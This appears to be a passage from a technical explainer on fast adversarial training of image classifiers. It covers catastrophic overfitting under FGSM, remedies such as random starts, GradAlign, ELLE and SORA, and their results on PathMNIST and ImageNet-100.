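FGSM training often works at first and then fails suddenly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero, often within a single epoch (one pass through the training images), while accuracy under FGSM rises. In the CIFAR-10 results Cevher presents, accuracy under ten steps of PGD peaked at 42.64% but was 1.49% by the end of training. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) credit Wong, Rice and Kolter with identifying this failure in 2020.

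A two-class model, which errs when its cross-entropy exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, shows how this can happen. Let s be the distance along the FGSM direction as a share of ε, so that s = 0 is the clean image and s = 1 is the FGSM example. The formulas are invented:

- Early in training, the loss is 0.3 + 0.5s. It is highest at s = 1, where it is 0.8, so FGSM finds the error.
- Later, the loss is 0.3 + 2.2s − 2.4s². It peaks at 0.80 near s = 0.46 and falls to 0.1 at s = 1.

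Training lowered the loss at s = 1, the only point it used, but left a peak between the clean image and that point, where the model misclassifies the image. FGSM now steps past this peak and produces an image that is easier to classify than the clean one. Further training on such images does not remove the peak, and PGD with small steps finds it. The training itself creates this form of gradient masking.

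Teymourian and colleagues found this pattern in a network trained with ε = 8/255. They varied the length of the FGSM step and reversed its direction. Accuracy fell sharply at steps of 2/255 and −6/255 but stayed high at 6/255 and −2/255. They call this "epsilon overfitting", because the network does well only at certain perturbation sizes.

### Why a random start helps fast training

To prevent catastrophic overfitting, Wong, Rice and Kolter started the single step from a random point in the ball. This can work while keeping the training fast. The random start can also shrink the perturbation. Plain FGSM moves every pixel by exactly ε, apart from pixels that reach black or white. With a random start, each pixel might instead begin at a uniform random point between −ε and ε, take a step of 1.25ε, and return to the edge of the ball if it has left it. About 62% of the pixels then end at the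 edge, and the rest are spread between 0.25ε and ε. The whole perturbation is about 11% shorter in ℓ2 than FGSM's.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion concluded later in 2020 that the random start helps mainly because of this shortening, and that the randomness itself matters little. A shorter step depends less on the loss being linear. They also found that the random start no longer prevents catastrophic overfitting when the budget ε is large enough, which makes sense because the shortened step grows in proportion to ε.

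Shorter perturbations are probably not the whole explanation. N-FGSM, a 2022 method by de Jorge and colleagues, avoids the collapse on common benchmarks even though its perturbations are longer, because it uses larger random noise and doesn't clip the result back to the ball. Teymourian and colleagues emphasize variety more, since a network can't lower the loss at just one distance if the distance keeps changing. But variety has limits too, as an N-FGSM network kept only 1.90% accuracy under AutoAttack on PathMNIST, a set of medical images.

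### Penalising a bent loss

Another approach adds a penalty to the training loss when the gradient changes direction inside the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign uses

λ · (1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η)))

where η is a random perturbation in the ball and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way and 2λ when they point in opposite directions. In the two-class example, the slope is 0.5 everywhere early in training, so there is no penalty. Later it is 2.2 at the clean image and −2.6 at the FGSM example, which gives the maximum penalty if η leads there. Lowering this penalty means differentiating a gradient, so each update needs extra backpropagation.

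Other methods penalise curvature, or encourage the loss to be locally linear, as ELLE (Rocamora and colleagues, 2024) does. Loss values alone are enough to detect curvature. In the later stage of the example, the loss halfway between the two ends is 0.8, whereas a linear loss would equal their average of 0.2. According to Teymourian and colleagues, ELLE keeps its robustness on difficult datasets but needs substantially more computation or memory than single-step training. They also warn that strong penalties can lower accuracy on clean images by restricting what the network can learn.

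### SORA

SORA, which Teymourian and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, changes the length of the step instead of adding a penalty. Let g be the gradient at the starting point, p its sign, and g′ the gradient after a step of α₀ along p. The loss initially rises along p at the rate ‖g‖₁, and after the step it rises at the rate p · g′. If the loss is quadratic, its slope changes steadily, so it reaches zero, and the loss its peak, at

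α* = α₀ / (1 − p · g′/‖g‖₁)

In the later stage of the two-class example, a full step changes the slope from 2.2 to −2.6. The formula gives 1/(1 + 2.6/2.2), or 0.46, which is exactly where the peak lies.

Training already computes g for the attack. It can get g′ from the backward pass that updates the weights, so this information about curvature takes almost no extra computation. But g′ comes too late to use on the current batch, so SORA keeps a running average of the slope ratio and uses it for the next batch, with a fixed α₀ of 0.02 and an upper limit of 2ε on α*. It then draws a separate step for each colour value, uniformly between 0 and α*. It clips the result to valid pixel values but not to the ball, so a training perturbation can reach 3ε.

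The cosine between the same two gradients, called PertAlign, also gives early warning of catastrophic overfitting. In an FGSM training run on CIFAR-10, it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the FGSM and PGD accuracies visibly separated. GradAlign's measure fell at the same time but takes more computation.

Teymourian and colleagues compared SORA with 15 other methods on six datasets. These are the accuracies in per cent for two of the harder ones, with ε = 8/255. AAER is a method that penalises adversarial examples whose loss is lower than the clean image's:

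| Training | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54 | 0.42 | 15.98 | 0.00 |
| N-FGSM | 74.86 | 1.90 | 49.38 | 15.52 |
| AAER | 81.43 | 1.89 | 48.26 | 17.18 |
| SORA | 84.88 | 35.54 | 57.26 | 18.56 |

SORA's advantage in robustness is very large on PathMNIST and small on ImageNet-100 (a 100-class subset of ImageNet). The other methods ran with the best settings from earlier work, which might have put them at a disadvantage on PathMNIST's medical images. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings, but found none that worked well on PathMNIST without performing significantly worse on other datasets.

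Tests of SORA's components suggest that the length of the step matters more than its variety. On PathMNIST, accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 45.56% to 17.23% without the formula for α*, but only to 45.35% without the random step sizes. These figures overstate robustness, since a SORA network's accuracy was about ten points lower under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest allowed step almost throughout, so the step size hardly adapted.

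### One start per epoch

The loss function used in the inner search matters as well as the number of steps. Cevher presents BETA, a method that attacks each wrong class separately using the difference of logits and trains on the strongest result. With ten-step attacks on CIFAR-10, its best accuracy under PGD was 45.67%, about a point below the 46.74% from ordinary PGD training. By the end of training, BETA was still at 45.39%, while PGD training had dropped to 39.90%. BETA requires nine attacks per image instead of one.

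Using the same computation for restarts within an epoch would make less sense. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD once per image in each epoch, because the next epoch brings a new random start anyway. Liang and colleagues' one-weight model shows the benefit of spreading runs over epochs. A search from a random x′ reaches the worst input if it starts above zero, which happens half of the time. Otherwise, the weight doesn't change. With a learning rate of 0.1, each success multiplies the worst-case loss by 0.64. Ten runs spread over ten epochs reduce that loss from 1 to 0.14 on average. Ten restarts in a single epoch almost always find the worst input, but they allow only one update, so the loss only falls to 0.64.

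This works because a later epoch can correct an error that an earlier one missed. It works less well when the basin is so small that the search rarely starts in it, even over hundreds of epochs, or when fixing one error brings back another, as happened when SoundnessBench's networks were trained.

During evaluation the weights are fixed, and there are no later epochs in which to try another starting point if the first is bad. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network with one start per epoch, but they needed restarts during evaluation to find many of its errors.
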